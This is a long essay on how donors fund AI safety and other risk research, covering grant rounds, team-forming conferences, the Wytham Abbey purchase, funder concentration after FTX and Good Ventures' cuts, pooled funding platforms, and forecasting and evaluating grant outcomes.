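Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the grant round. It had read the first-round proposals and concluded that $6m would leave good ones unfunded, and it thought Musk's contribution was unlikely to rise. Open Philanthropy also wanted the round to go well because it was the first to seek mainstream academic work on AI safety. Strong applicants who were turned away might lose interest in the subject, so Open Philanthropy wasn't very worried that some of the projects could have found money elsewhere.

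The institute had to spend Musk's $6m evenly, at $2m a year, which made it hard to use the full amount if any project ran for less than three years. Open Philanthropy's grant filled some of the gaps, and its staff helped applicants spread their budgets over a longer period. The organisers also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants then wondered whether a long application was worth the effort, and applicants from leading institutions withdrew a few strong proposals between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why the winning projects included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

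Open Philanthropy also had reservations about its partner, the institute, which was asking it for money while advising it on the quality of the proposals. The institute's estimate of how many first-round proposals were very strong turned out to be too high.

### What the round produced

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports results from a year and a half into the projects. The Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or simply attended. These totals include work that would have happened anyway.

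Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the round and then joined Open Philanthropy, sorted many of the projects by how useful they looked:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the round.
- Eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism who might well have done something similar anyway.
- Six were on policy and strategy, and Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have funded them itself.

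Dewey had low confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He was also judging a round he had worked on, but he picked out only 13 of the 37, which suggests he wasn't trying to make the round look good.

When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight projects were going to miss out on funding. Its contribution came to roughly $150,000 for each, though the panel might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. By 2017, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy may also have changed which projects won by supplying a reviewer, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He argued that 11 proposals deserved a second look. Ten of them advanced and four won grants.

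Some of the effects were outside the round. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. One grant supported a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy couldn't say how much its money had contributed to effects like these, but thought its share was probably small because the round would have gone ahead without it. Howie Lempel, who managed the grant, believed the benefits justified the money but was less sure that they justified his time.

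Any funder that uses new money to attract outsiders risks supporting researchers who relabel their existing work and then carry on as before. Open Philanthropy became more worried about this happening with safety research. The average grant was only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost, and it is easier to add that amount to an existing project than to build a new project around it.

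### Teams that form at the meeting

Scialog, a series of conferences that the American charity Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA) has run since 2010, is mainly meant to help scientists find collaborators, which a call for proposals leaves them to do themselves. At its April 2026 meeting on automating chemistry laboratories, 45 early-career scientists spent a few days in Tucson talking in assigned groups, forming teams of two or three with people they had never worked with, and writing and pitching 22 proposals. According to RCSA (2026), seven teams won, and 15 researchers will receive $60,000 each, or $900,000 in total.

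RCSA records who sat with whom, which makes Scialog unusually easy to study. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh et al., 2021) covers four conferences with 254 participants and 4,897 possible pairs. Each conference had discussion groups of about ten and smaller groups of three or four. Pairs who went on to apply together had spent 63% more time in conversation than other pairs, after adjusting for group size, which is equivalent to another 15 minutes in a group of four.

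RCSA assigned the groups, so participants couldn't choose to join people they got on with. It used a computer program that mixed disciplines and tried to separate people who already knew each other. For one conference, Zajdela and colleagues took 2,500 other schedules that the program had rated about as highly as the one RCSA used, and calculated how much time the pairs who later collaborated would have spent together under each. The real schedule gave these pairs more time together than over 99% of the alternatives, and the few exceptions had the same small groups as the real one. If the schedule had made no difference to who collaborated, it would be expected to give these pairs a typical amount of time together.

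Among pairs who hadn't known each other, the odds of applying together were 0.15 if they had shared a small group and 0.017 if they hadn't. This 8.7-fold difference is far larger than the 75% increase from sharing a room at Harvard.

Nearly everyone at Scialog joins a team, since that is how to get the money, and 88% of participants at in-person meetings submit a proposal. The groups therefore mostly affect who works with whom, and the result doesn't imply eight times as many collaborations. This is useful to a funder who wants particular combinations, such as a virologist with a ventilation engineer, but it is much weaker evidence that the meeting creates research that wouldn't otherwise exist. The study also doesn't follow teams past the application, and three of its six authors worked for RCSA.

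In a later analysis of three-person teams, *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) found that half an hour together in a group of three was associated with 22 times higher odds of forming a team. The same amount of time between only two of the three was associated with 2.4 times higher odds. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and only 52 such teams formed. But an organiser who wants three specialists to work together can easily seat them at the same table.

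Assigned groups also seem to work online. RCSA's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025) reports that time in an assigned group had a similar effect on who teamed up at five virtual Scialogs and four in-person ones. The virtual meetings were about half as good at building a wider community, and slightly fewer people (80%) submitted a proposal. The poor results for online attendees at EA Global may therefore be partly because those conferences arrange little for them, although all the virtual Scialogs took place during the pandemic, when people had few alternatives.

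### Sandpits

Public funders use a longer version of the same idea. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council calls it a *sandpit*, and the US National Science Foundation runs similar events called Ideas Labs. Researchers apply for a place, and typically 20 to 30 from different fields spend about five days together. They first discuss what the problem is, then form teams and develop projects while mentors and other participants criticise them. A panel recommends which projects to fund from money the funder has already set aside.

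A sandpit usually leads to a full research grant, whereas a Scialog award is seed money for testing whether an idea deserves more funding. What mentors observe during a sandpit's week therefore has more influence. They see how a team handles disagreement, which they couldn't learn from a written proposal. They also see who is good at casual conversation, and may find it hard to separate that from how well someone handles disagreement.

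### Research money that comes with a desk

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, runs hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* program offers grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, as well as office space and computing. Applicants can ask for any combination, but it gives priority to people who will work from a hub regularly or come for concentrated periods. It considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases, because it thinks the value comes from working alongside others.

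The call had a deadline of 31 October 2026 and a review time of about three months. It covered AI safety topics, such as insurance against AI risks and ways for people and AI systems to coordinate, but also nanotechnology and the preservation of bodies for later revival. A donor who cares only about catastrophic risk would want to know how much of the money goes to each topic. Applicants could also let the institute share their proposal with another possible funder, which saved them from filling in a second form.

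The Stanton Foundation funds something similar for nuclear risk. Its fellowships pay researchers to spend a period at a university centre or think tank that works on nuclear security. The fellow gets a salary and colleagues who know the subject, and the foundation doesn't have to maintain a building of its own.

People at a hub have months to find out whether they work well together, compared with days at a conference. But hubs favour people who can live in San Francisco or Berlin, and a hub's benefits are hard to separate from those of the grant. A funder could learn something about the hub's effect by asking members which of their projects began with someone they met there, and comparing the answers with those of the few grantees who received only money.

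### Forecasting

Donors have also paid for both meetings and research in forecasting, usually as separate grants. The Puerto Rico conference included a three-hour session on how and when people might create human-level AI. The session let leading researchers hear how much they disagreed, but the discussion was private and nobody can score it. The grant round that followed paid for AI Impacts, a project to study when AI will be able to do almost anything a person can, as the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* records. AI Impacts went on to publish surveys of AI researchers that anyone can check and repeat.

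Manifest, a conference in Berkeley organised by people from the prediction-market site Manifold, brings together traders, researchers and forecasting platform staff. The argument for such an event is that attendees work in small, scattered groups and can copy each other's methods. An objection is that the field's main difficulty is getting officials and executives to use forecasts, and a gathering of people who already like forecasting does little to solve it.

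Research grants haven't removed that difficulty either. Donors have paid for many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but the dates differ by almost 20 years, and someone deciding between a student group and a research grant still has to choose between them. A combined grant could begin with a specific decision. For example, a health ministry could bring a decision with a deadline to a small workshop, and the funder would then pay forecasters to answer the questions on which that decision depends.

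### Setting up a combined grant

A funder first has to decide how many people to invite, because each attendee leaves less money for research. Suppose the foundation copies Scialog for its pandemic work. It pays $2,500 per person for the meeting, receives about one proposal for every two people, and gives each winning team about $130,000. The cost per person is assumed, but the other numbers are close to the 2026 figures.

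| | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the meeting | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Left for research | $350,000 | $425,000 |
| Proposals | 29 | 15 |
| Teams funded | 2 | 3 |
| Success rate | 7% | 20% |

Scialog has usually funded between 17% and 33% of proposals. At the larger meeting's 7%, nearly everyone would spend several days on a plan the foundation can't pay for. The smaller meeting looks better if the foundation knows which 30 people to invite. If it doesn't, it could follow the Future of Life Institute and open the competition to people who didn't attend. No team could build the sewage sensor for $130,000, but one might find out whether the method works.

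The foundation should announce the sum in advance so that people can judge whether to come. It may also want to keep some back. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute said it planned to hold $4m of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising. If the foundation spends everything on the first round, a team with a good early result will have to look for another donor just as its work becomes more valuable.

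Paying quickly keeps a new team together, since its members all have other jobs to return to. But it also leaves outside experts less time to read the proposals. A reasonable compromise is to pay a few thousand dollars within weeks for a first test, and the rest of the grant after a proper review.

The last difficulty is that charm can help scientists win funding at a meeting. Zajdela and colleagues found that neither how long team members had talked nor how well they had known each other was significantly linked to whether their proposal won. This is mildly reassuring, but RCSA funded only 25 of the 109 proposals in the study, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias. In 2026, three scientists each belonged to two of the seven winning teams, which may be because they had the best ideas or because everyone wanted to work with them.

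RCSA limits the number of awards one person can receive, and three members of winning teams took part without pay in 2026 because they had reached the limit. Assigning people to groups also helps, because shy engineers then meet as many people as confident ones. The foundation could also send the written proposals, without names, to reviewers who weren't at the meeting. It should be more careful about copying the rule that teammates must never have worked together. The rule stops established partners from collecting money for work they would have done anyway, but it also excludes pairs who know they work well together and have never had the money to study pandemics.

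## Harms that a cost estimate leaves out

An estimate in research-years leaves out the harm a meeting may do to other groups' fundraising. Suppose the pandemic foundation finds a country house that will host its meeting for less than a university would charge. This lowers the cost per attendee and the cost of each research-year the meeting produces. But if a newspaper prints a photograph of the house beside a story about charity money, laboratories that had nothing to do with the event may find it harder to raise funds.

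### Wytham Abbey

Effective Ventures, the federation of effective altruism organisations, bought Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford, in April 2022. It paid just under £15m, according to *Guy Raveh's Quick takes*. Open Philanthropy gave £17.3m for the purchase, renovation and running costs. The house was intended as a permanent venue for workshops and retreats, modelled on those the Rockefeller and Brocher foundations fund.

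The project's supporters had calculated that owning the house would cost roughly as much as renting venues for events that would happen anyway. A commenter on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, the 2024 post announcing its closure, suggested a rougher method, assuming that a building costs its owner 5% of its value a year. For a £15m house, that is £750,000 a year, or £37,500 per event if it hosts 20 events a year. The same commenter guessed that rooms for 25 people for four nights in Oxford might cost $20,000. On those numbers, to be worth owning, the house had to be very busy or make the events much better.

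Open Philanthropy reviewed the project before deciding whether to keep funding it. The reviewer counted the rent that visiting groups saved, the events that would not have happened without a free venue, and the better conversations that a secluded house might allow. The running costs alone exceeded what Open Philanthropy would now pay for those benefits. The project would have comfortably passed the standard it used before November 2022, when money seemed plentiful.

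By then the purchase had done other damage. Berger wrote that he should have objected to the grant, but had missed how easily people could mock an "effective altruist castle" and how much this would hurt organisations that had no part in the decision. One commenter guessed that community builders whose budgets had shrunk were having to defend the castle. Another thought it wrong to treat the problem as one of appearances, because outsiders have a good reason to trust a charity less if it buys a manor and keeps its calculations private.

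Oliver Habryka objected to the sale. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. He believed that concern about publicity had driven the decision, and that funders who abandon projects because of how they look will invite more attacks. The reviewer replied that publicity was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three, and ranked it below things like the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

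Habryka also predicted that Effective Ventures would have to wait years for a buyer or accept a very low price. It completed the sale of the manor house in November 2025 for £5.95m, according to the charity's accounts as reported in Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The loss was about £9m, enough to fund 20 projects at the Alignment Project's average amount per project. Effective Ventures blamed the market for country estates and did not want to risk waiting for it to recover.

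Open Philanthropy had partly protected itself by agreeing with Effective Ventures beforehand that it could ask for a sale if the venue proved poor value. That agreement ended the running costs but couldn't recover the purchase price or restore anyone's reputation. Berger has since raised the standard for grants that could look extravagant. Donors can also watch for an early warning sign: the people proposing the expense would rather not explain it to a stranger. Renting an ordinary building avoids most of the trouble. One commenter noticed that almost nobody complains about rented venues, even when they cost more per person.

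### Friends who fund each other

A connection made at a conference, which the organisers count as a success, becomes a conflict of interest if one person later judges the other's grant application. This happens often in a small field because the same few hundred people meet at events, recommend each other for jobs and move between making grants and receiving them.

One critic of the Wytham sale began by disclosing his own ties. He had organised or attended several events at the house and had friends in every organisation involved. He also led one group that Open Philanthropy funded and another that had sponsored a different venue purchase. Readers can weigh his argument despite these ties only because he disclosed them.

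A donor should worry when nobody can find a competent reviewer who doesn't know the applicant. Reviewers can declare their ties and stay out of decisions about friends, and the funder can pay at least one person from a neighbouring field to read the same proposals. Publishing reviewers' names also helps, though it exposes them to lobbying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of its twelve evaluators. The other three chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders can't check them for conflicts.

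### When everyone agrees

People who meet often and depend on the same funder may also come to think alike. A commenter on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, a 2024 forum discussion, reported meeting people who treated the way Open Philanthropy divided its budget as evidence of how they should divide their own time or money. That is an early sign of this problem, since the budget partly reflects what its donors like.

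American AI policy offers a more serious case. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a 2026 draft bill that would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it forcefully, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor. They expected a better deal later, and their allies, including child-safety groups and labour unions, would not have accepted this one. Leicht liked the draft, but he calls neither supporting nor rejecting it unreasonable. He objects that nearly all of the movement's influence in Washington is committed to one strategy, so a politician who cares about safety but disagrees about tactics has no other group to turn to.

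A funder can address this by supporting a competent group that disagrees with one it already supports. Conference organisers can invite a few informed critics and give them time on the programme.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised very large sums to people working on catastrophic risk. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. The promised money disappeared, and the public lost some of its trust in effective altruism. Moskovitz, whose money was separate, found that outsiders now saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

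None of the money for Wytham Abbey came from FTX, as Shakeel Hashim pointed out in a comment quoted in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey?*, but the association between the two has lasted. More than three years after FTX went bankrupt, Civil Society's headline about the sale still used the phrase "crypto-backed charity", even though the article itself describes the grant as non-crypto support.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated Effective Ventures after the bankruptcy. It found weaknesses in governance and accepted that the trustees had tried to correct them. Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations and then wind down. If one of those organisations fails now, the others are less likely to fail too. A donor can look for the same risk elsewhere by checking how many groups share a name, a legal entity and a main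 funder.

The scandal's harm to the wider field is hard to measure because nobody knows how much faster the field would have grown without it. By one rough estimate, the number of people working in AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so the scandal didn't stop recruitment.

### When research does harm

Some safety research also makes dangerous technology more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the early work on this method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Defenders of the work can reply that companies would have found something similar anyway, and that a safety method is no use unless someone adopts it.

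In a starker case from biosecurity, two teams with American government funding altered bird flu in 2011 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for, but other people could use the results to make the same mutations.

The sewage sensor carries a milder form of this risk, because a laboratory that tests what its sensor misses also learns how a virus could escape detection. In any project, it is an early warning sign if the first people eager to use the result want it for something other than safety. Before paying, the foundation can ask who these first users are likely to be and agree with the laboratory on which details to publish.

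A second harm is that researchers study what their funder likes. Work on whether AI systems could have feelings or interests lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 and became eligible for it again in October 2025. Such changes make it hard to plan a doctorate around a funder's preferences. A donor may also notice applicants using its favourite phrases to describe work they were already doing. Having independent panels choose projects helps, especially when a funder has a stake in the results. UK AISI, which runs the Alignment Project, lists £5.6m from OpenAI, about a fifth of the £27m total. That doesn't show that OpenAI influenced which projects were chosen, but it is a reason to keep OpenAI out of the selection.

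Donors can also do harm by choosing whatever is easiest to measure. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects new philanthropists to put a lot of money into "legible, safe choices" and miss small or strange opportunities. One person connected with Manifold, the prediction-market company, thought its projects were at first too hard for Open Philanthropy to understand and, once established, looked like a risk to Open Philanthropy's reputation. This is weak evidence because it is an applicant's guess about a rejection.

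A donor funding the sensor would be tempted to pay for accuracy on stored samples, which a laboratory can report every month, instead of a winter of messy trials in a working sewer. If a device that no city could use would still meet every milestone in a proposal, the donor has probably chosen the wrong milestones.

### When Good Ventures left

Any grantee with one main donor can lose most of its income for reasons unrelated to its work. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety at $400m and that of Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, at $60m. Its figures are often best guesses. It expects the two to spend $1bn and $350m in 2026, which would reduce the ratio from nearly seven to one to about three to one.

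In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. It told grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. The foundation had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage with everything it funded. Commenters said the areas included wild animals, farmed invertebrates and the minds of AI systems. Good Ventures also stopped supporting much of the rationality community, a network centred on LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning and took an early interest in AI risk.

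Moskovitz wrote in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* that he thought the rationality community welcomed people with extreme opinions as long as they were right about something unpopular. He didn't want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed, and he preferred giving up some valuable grants to remaining responsible for that community. He denied that publicity was his only concern, and said that attention, energy and political influence run out sooner than money.

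Moskovitz had also considered giving money to an independent body that would choose the grants, but colleagues persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. In 2019, for example, his organisation gave a grant to a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco prosecutor. Many residents held Moskovitz responsible for the prosecutor, though he hadn't voted for him.

Habryka accused Good Ventures of running a blacklist. Lightcone works on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, but he said Lightcone's associations now made it ineligible. Moskovitz answered that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to make broad cuts. Habryka also said Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged him from building ways for other donors to enter the field. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

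Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the Navigation Fund promised to sustain its insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. Lightcone Infrastructure, another grantee, turned to private donors, and its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1.46m raised towards a $2m goal.

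In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its decision and agreed to consider work on AI minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some other areas. Commenters had argued over whether Open Philanthropy would fund anything on the American right. They found past grants to a conservative group's criminal justice programme and a centrist think tank, so a complete ban seems unlikely, but the October change suggests that some restriction had existed.

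A donor who stops funding an organization can at least do so gradually. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records an earlier "exit grant" of $370,000 for work it no longer planned to support. Preventing dependence on one donor takes longer. One commenter observed that nonprofits usually receive about what their work costs, which leaves nothing for finding new donors, and suggested spending 20–40% of Open Philanthropy's money on this kind of growth. That seems high, but a small share of each grant would help. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, but that money was still only about a fifth of its giving.

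### Too much money at once

The expected wealth from AI companies could end the dependence on one couple but create a different problem. Leicht warns that employees who want to influence American AI policy will find only a few advocacy groups able to take their money. The employees may give nothing, or they may give more than the groups can use well, which would provoke opponents and could make politicians avoid the subject. Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

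Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to address the more general problem. It is a shared platform for evaluating and funding proposals. Applicants submit one proposal, and funders can read it themselves, follow the advice of evaluators they trust or bring in their own evaluators. *Lightcone Commons* names Tallinn and Moskovitz as two of the largest funders in the first round, although Habryka is one of Moskovitz's fiercest critics.

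Funders and evaluators enter the order in which they would spend their money, and the software divides the cost of any project that several of them want. Suppose one funder has $3m and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1m and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. This removes the temptation to wait and hope that the other funder will pay.

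No funder can veto another's grant, which protects unusual projects. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%, so $500,000 of grants would cost the foundation another $25,000. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15m to $25m, with a new round every three months. He suggests that a funder without a trusted evaluator spend about ten hours choosing one, or 50 hours choosing projects directly.

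Lightcone Commons could also reduce the strain on evaluators by letting them ignore subjects they don't know. Mowshowitz, who evaluates for both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, says the fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications after the first filter. Evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application.

The platform is less certain to produce varied opinions. Evaluators read each other's notes and earn more if funders follow them, so several could make the same mistake. The platform also can't fund an organisation that nobody has founded, and Leicht worries about a shortage of organisations. Donors in nuclear risk have pooled their efforts too. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications for 12 grants worth $5.44m.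 A joint call spares applicants a separate form for every donor, but a rejected project may lose several possible donors at once.

### A profession or a community

These harms have intensified a debate over what funders should build. One option is a professional AI safety field, in which employers hire people for their skills, with little regard for their beliefs. The other is a community whose members share values, such as a commitment to doing as much good as possible, and decide for themselves what those values imply.

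Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, prefers the community but fairly describes the case for a profession. An accountant can work for a safety group without becoming vegan or pledging part of her salary. Governments and companies find a profession easier to deal with, and a scandal among people with strange views is less likely to discredit it. He thinks professionalisation was a sensible experiment before FTX collapsed and became the only safe option afterwards.

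He objects that a profession teaches people its current conclusions. The leaders he most admires began by asking how to do good and worked out their own view of the world, so they can tell when a plan has stopped making sense. People who came for a well-defined research job may find it harder to tell. He is recruiting a co-founder for a project to revive local effective altruism communities, so he has a stake in the answer.

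Some of his readers doubted that the old community could return. One argued that it grew out of circumstances that no longer exist. Another said that people can't both trust their methods more than their conclusions and treat AI safety as settled. A third still held the movement's values but worked on other problems, and found that its conferences were now largely conversations with AI specialists who could rarely help. This reader also said that funding outside AI had dried up. When someone listed large increases for global health and animal welfare, the reader admitted overstating the point a bit but thought they were both more or less right.

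For most jobs, recruiting for professional skill rather than shared values seems right, because an engineer's work doesn't depend on her moral philosophy. The case for shared values is stronger for people who choose what the field should work on, although a donor would need to find members willing to disagree with their funder. The pandemic foundation can invite ventilation engineers without asking what they think about the far future. It might still want to invite two or three people who would tell it if work on pandemics were no longer the best use of its money.

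## Predicting results before a grant and checking them after

A year after its conference, the pandemic foundation will hear about a new collaboration or two and may decide that these are what it paid for. It can guard against this by writing down, before making the grant, what it expects to happen, how likely each result is and when someone will check.

A useful forecast describes an outcome that a stranger could verify, such as "at least five attendees will start full-time work on the problem within 18 months" rather than "the conference will strengthen the field." The probability should follow from the estimate that justified the grant. In the worked example, a conference for 400 people roughly matched a research grant if 1% of them entered the field. At that rate, the chance of five or more entrants is about 37%. It is 5% at an entry rate of 0.5%, and 90% at 2%. A grantmaker who uses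 a 2% rate to argue for the conference, but forecasts only a 50% chance of five or more entrants, doesn't believe the argument.

The foundation might forecast a 70% chance that the sewage sensor will detect a test virus in a working sewer by month 18, and a 25% chance that a water utility will still be paying to run it a year after the grant ends. The second forecast bears more directly on whether the grant was worth making.

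A forecast can come true even if the grant had no effect, so the grantmaker can also estimate the probability of the same outcome without the grant. It can check this second estimate only for proposals it turns down.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Someone can be calibrated without knowing much. If half of all milestones are met, a grantmaker who predicts 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose between grants.

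The *Brier score* also rewards telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose three grantmakers forecast whether grantees will meet the same ten milestones. The grantees meet four of the five that look likely and one of the five that look unlikely.

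| Grantmaker | Forecast for the likely five | Forecast for the unlikely five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% to everything | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated and informed | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Informed but overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

The second grantmaker received a penalty of 0.04 for each of the eight good forecasts and 0.64 for each of the two bad ones, an average of 0.16. The third sorted the milestones equally well but received a penalty of 1 for each of the two surprises.

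### How well grantmakers predict

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 forecasts about their grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that 1,345 of these were due and that staff had scored 743 of those as true or false. The bands below are a selection.

| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
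| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The forecasts were well calibrated except for the near-certain ones, of which there were only eight. The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 the staff would have got by saying 50% every time. Miscalibration accounts for only about 0.004 of the score. The staff knew roughly how uncertain they were but weren't good at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto notes that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and doubts whether spending longer would be worth it.

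The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and could have given themselves the benefit of the doubt. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, mainly because staff waited until a grant came up for renewal, so the scored ones may not be typical. A few forecasts depended on the funder's own behaviour, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. The results cover all of Open Philanthropy's work, including campaigns for hens, and don't show whether conferences are harder to predict than research.

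Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but says its grantmakers still often make forecasts about their grants. It does not seem to have published newer accuracy figures. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that GiveWell's researchers considered unlikely happened somewhat more often than they had predicted, and events they considered likely happened somewhat less often. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timing, so the pandemic foundation should probably add a few months to any date an applicant proposes.

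### Following up a conference

The organisers need to start before the event, because people don't reliably remember what they had been planning to do.

1. On the application form, ask what the person expects to be doing in 18 months and which other programmes they have attended. Ask for permission to look up their later career, whether or not they get a place.
2. Ask again 6 and 18 months after the event, and look up anyone who doesn't reply.
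3. Choose about 20 of the reported results at random and check each with someone else, such as the new employer.
4. Divide the credit for each result by a rule written down before the event.

The second step matters because people with good news are more likely to answer. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns of this bias in a 2025 survey of former MATS fellows, which drew 123 replies. Suppose 100 of the conference's 400 attendees reply and three of them have entered the field. The entry rate is 3% if the other 300 did equally well, and 0.75% if none of them entered. By the worked example's figures, the conference easily beats the research grant at 3% but loses to it at 0.75%. Most people's jobs are on LinkedIn, so the organisers can look up the attendees who don't reply.

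*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) suggests that when the organisers call an employer, they should ask who the other finalists were and what would have happened if this person hadn't applied, because a placement adds nothing to the field if someone equally good would have taken the job.

A funder could subtract the chance that a career change would have happened anyway, then divide the remaining credit equally among the programs that contributed. Suppose an engineer who now works full-time on air filtration names a conference, an online course and a fellowship as influences, and thinks there was a 40% chance she would have made the move without any of them. The funder would split the remaining 0.6 of a career three ways, giving the conference 0.2. Equal shares are arbitrary, but they prevent double counting. To decide whether to cancel the conference, the funder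 would still need to know what she would have done with only the course and the fellowship.

### Comparing people who got in with people who didn't

Even honest and verified answers can't show what attendees would have done without the event. The best way to estimate this is to follow similar people who applied but didn't get a place. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, and found that none had published such a comparison. After her audit, the training programme ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it aimed to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

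A lottery gives the clearest comparison, and organisers can run one without turning away their best applicants. The Graduate Applications International Network, which helps African students apply for graduate degrees in economics, admitted its most outstanding candidates directly and filled the remaining places at random from a middle group it considered qualified. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026), in *Applying to International Opportunity*, followed 66 people who won a place in the lottery and 56 who didn't. Of those who didn't, 16% enrolled in Europe or North America, and winning a place raised that share by 15 percentage points.

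With groups of that size, a simple calculation gives an interval from about zero to 30 points. A conference is unlikely to have as large an effect, because the programme also paid application fees, which many applicants could not afford. All three authors had helped lead the programme before the study, but they had registered the trial publicly. The trial also shows that a small organisation can run a lottery.

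Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to a lottery there when commenting on the audit. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he thinks that giving them weaker ones could do lasting damage when advanced AI may be only a few years away. His objection is strongest against a lottery among all applicants. A commenter in *Have you thought about including randomisation to facilitate evaluation?* discussed a lottery for 250 coaching places with 500 applicants. It would fill every place, but not with the 250 most promising people. The commenter still thought it was almost certainly worth doing, since nobody had yet run a randomised study. A lottery among only borderline applicants would lower the quality of those selected much less, because selectors can barely tell these applicants apart.

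If the organisers have already chosen their attendees, they can compare applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, as Jacob and Lefgren did with NIH grants. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) used it on applicants to all 35 public universities in Texas, and found that those who barely got in were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree than those who barely missed. Thomas-Walters proposes using the same design for AI safety programmes, which already hold the application scores. The main outcome would be full-time work in the field 18 months after the decision. She adds that a programme needs either applicants' consent or a documented legal basis to use their data this way.

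A reader who works with ML4Good said that its courses exist mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, whom this design would never compare with anyone. Thomas-Walters answered that these people are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. She may be right, but neither has data. The result is most useful for deciding whether to add places, since those would go to people near the line. Another reader pointed out that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish only a good result. To prevent this, the organisers should register the outcome and method in advance, and have the outcomes recorded by someone who doesn't know who attended.

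Neither design is possible if the event accepts everyone. *Can a summer make a difference?* (Becker, Rouse and Chen, 2016) evaluated an economics summer programme by comparing its participants with applicants who didn't attend, adjusting for their backgrounds. This method is easier to arrange but, like the matched comparisons at the Gordon conferences, less convincing.

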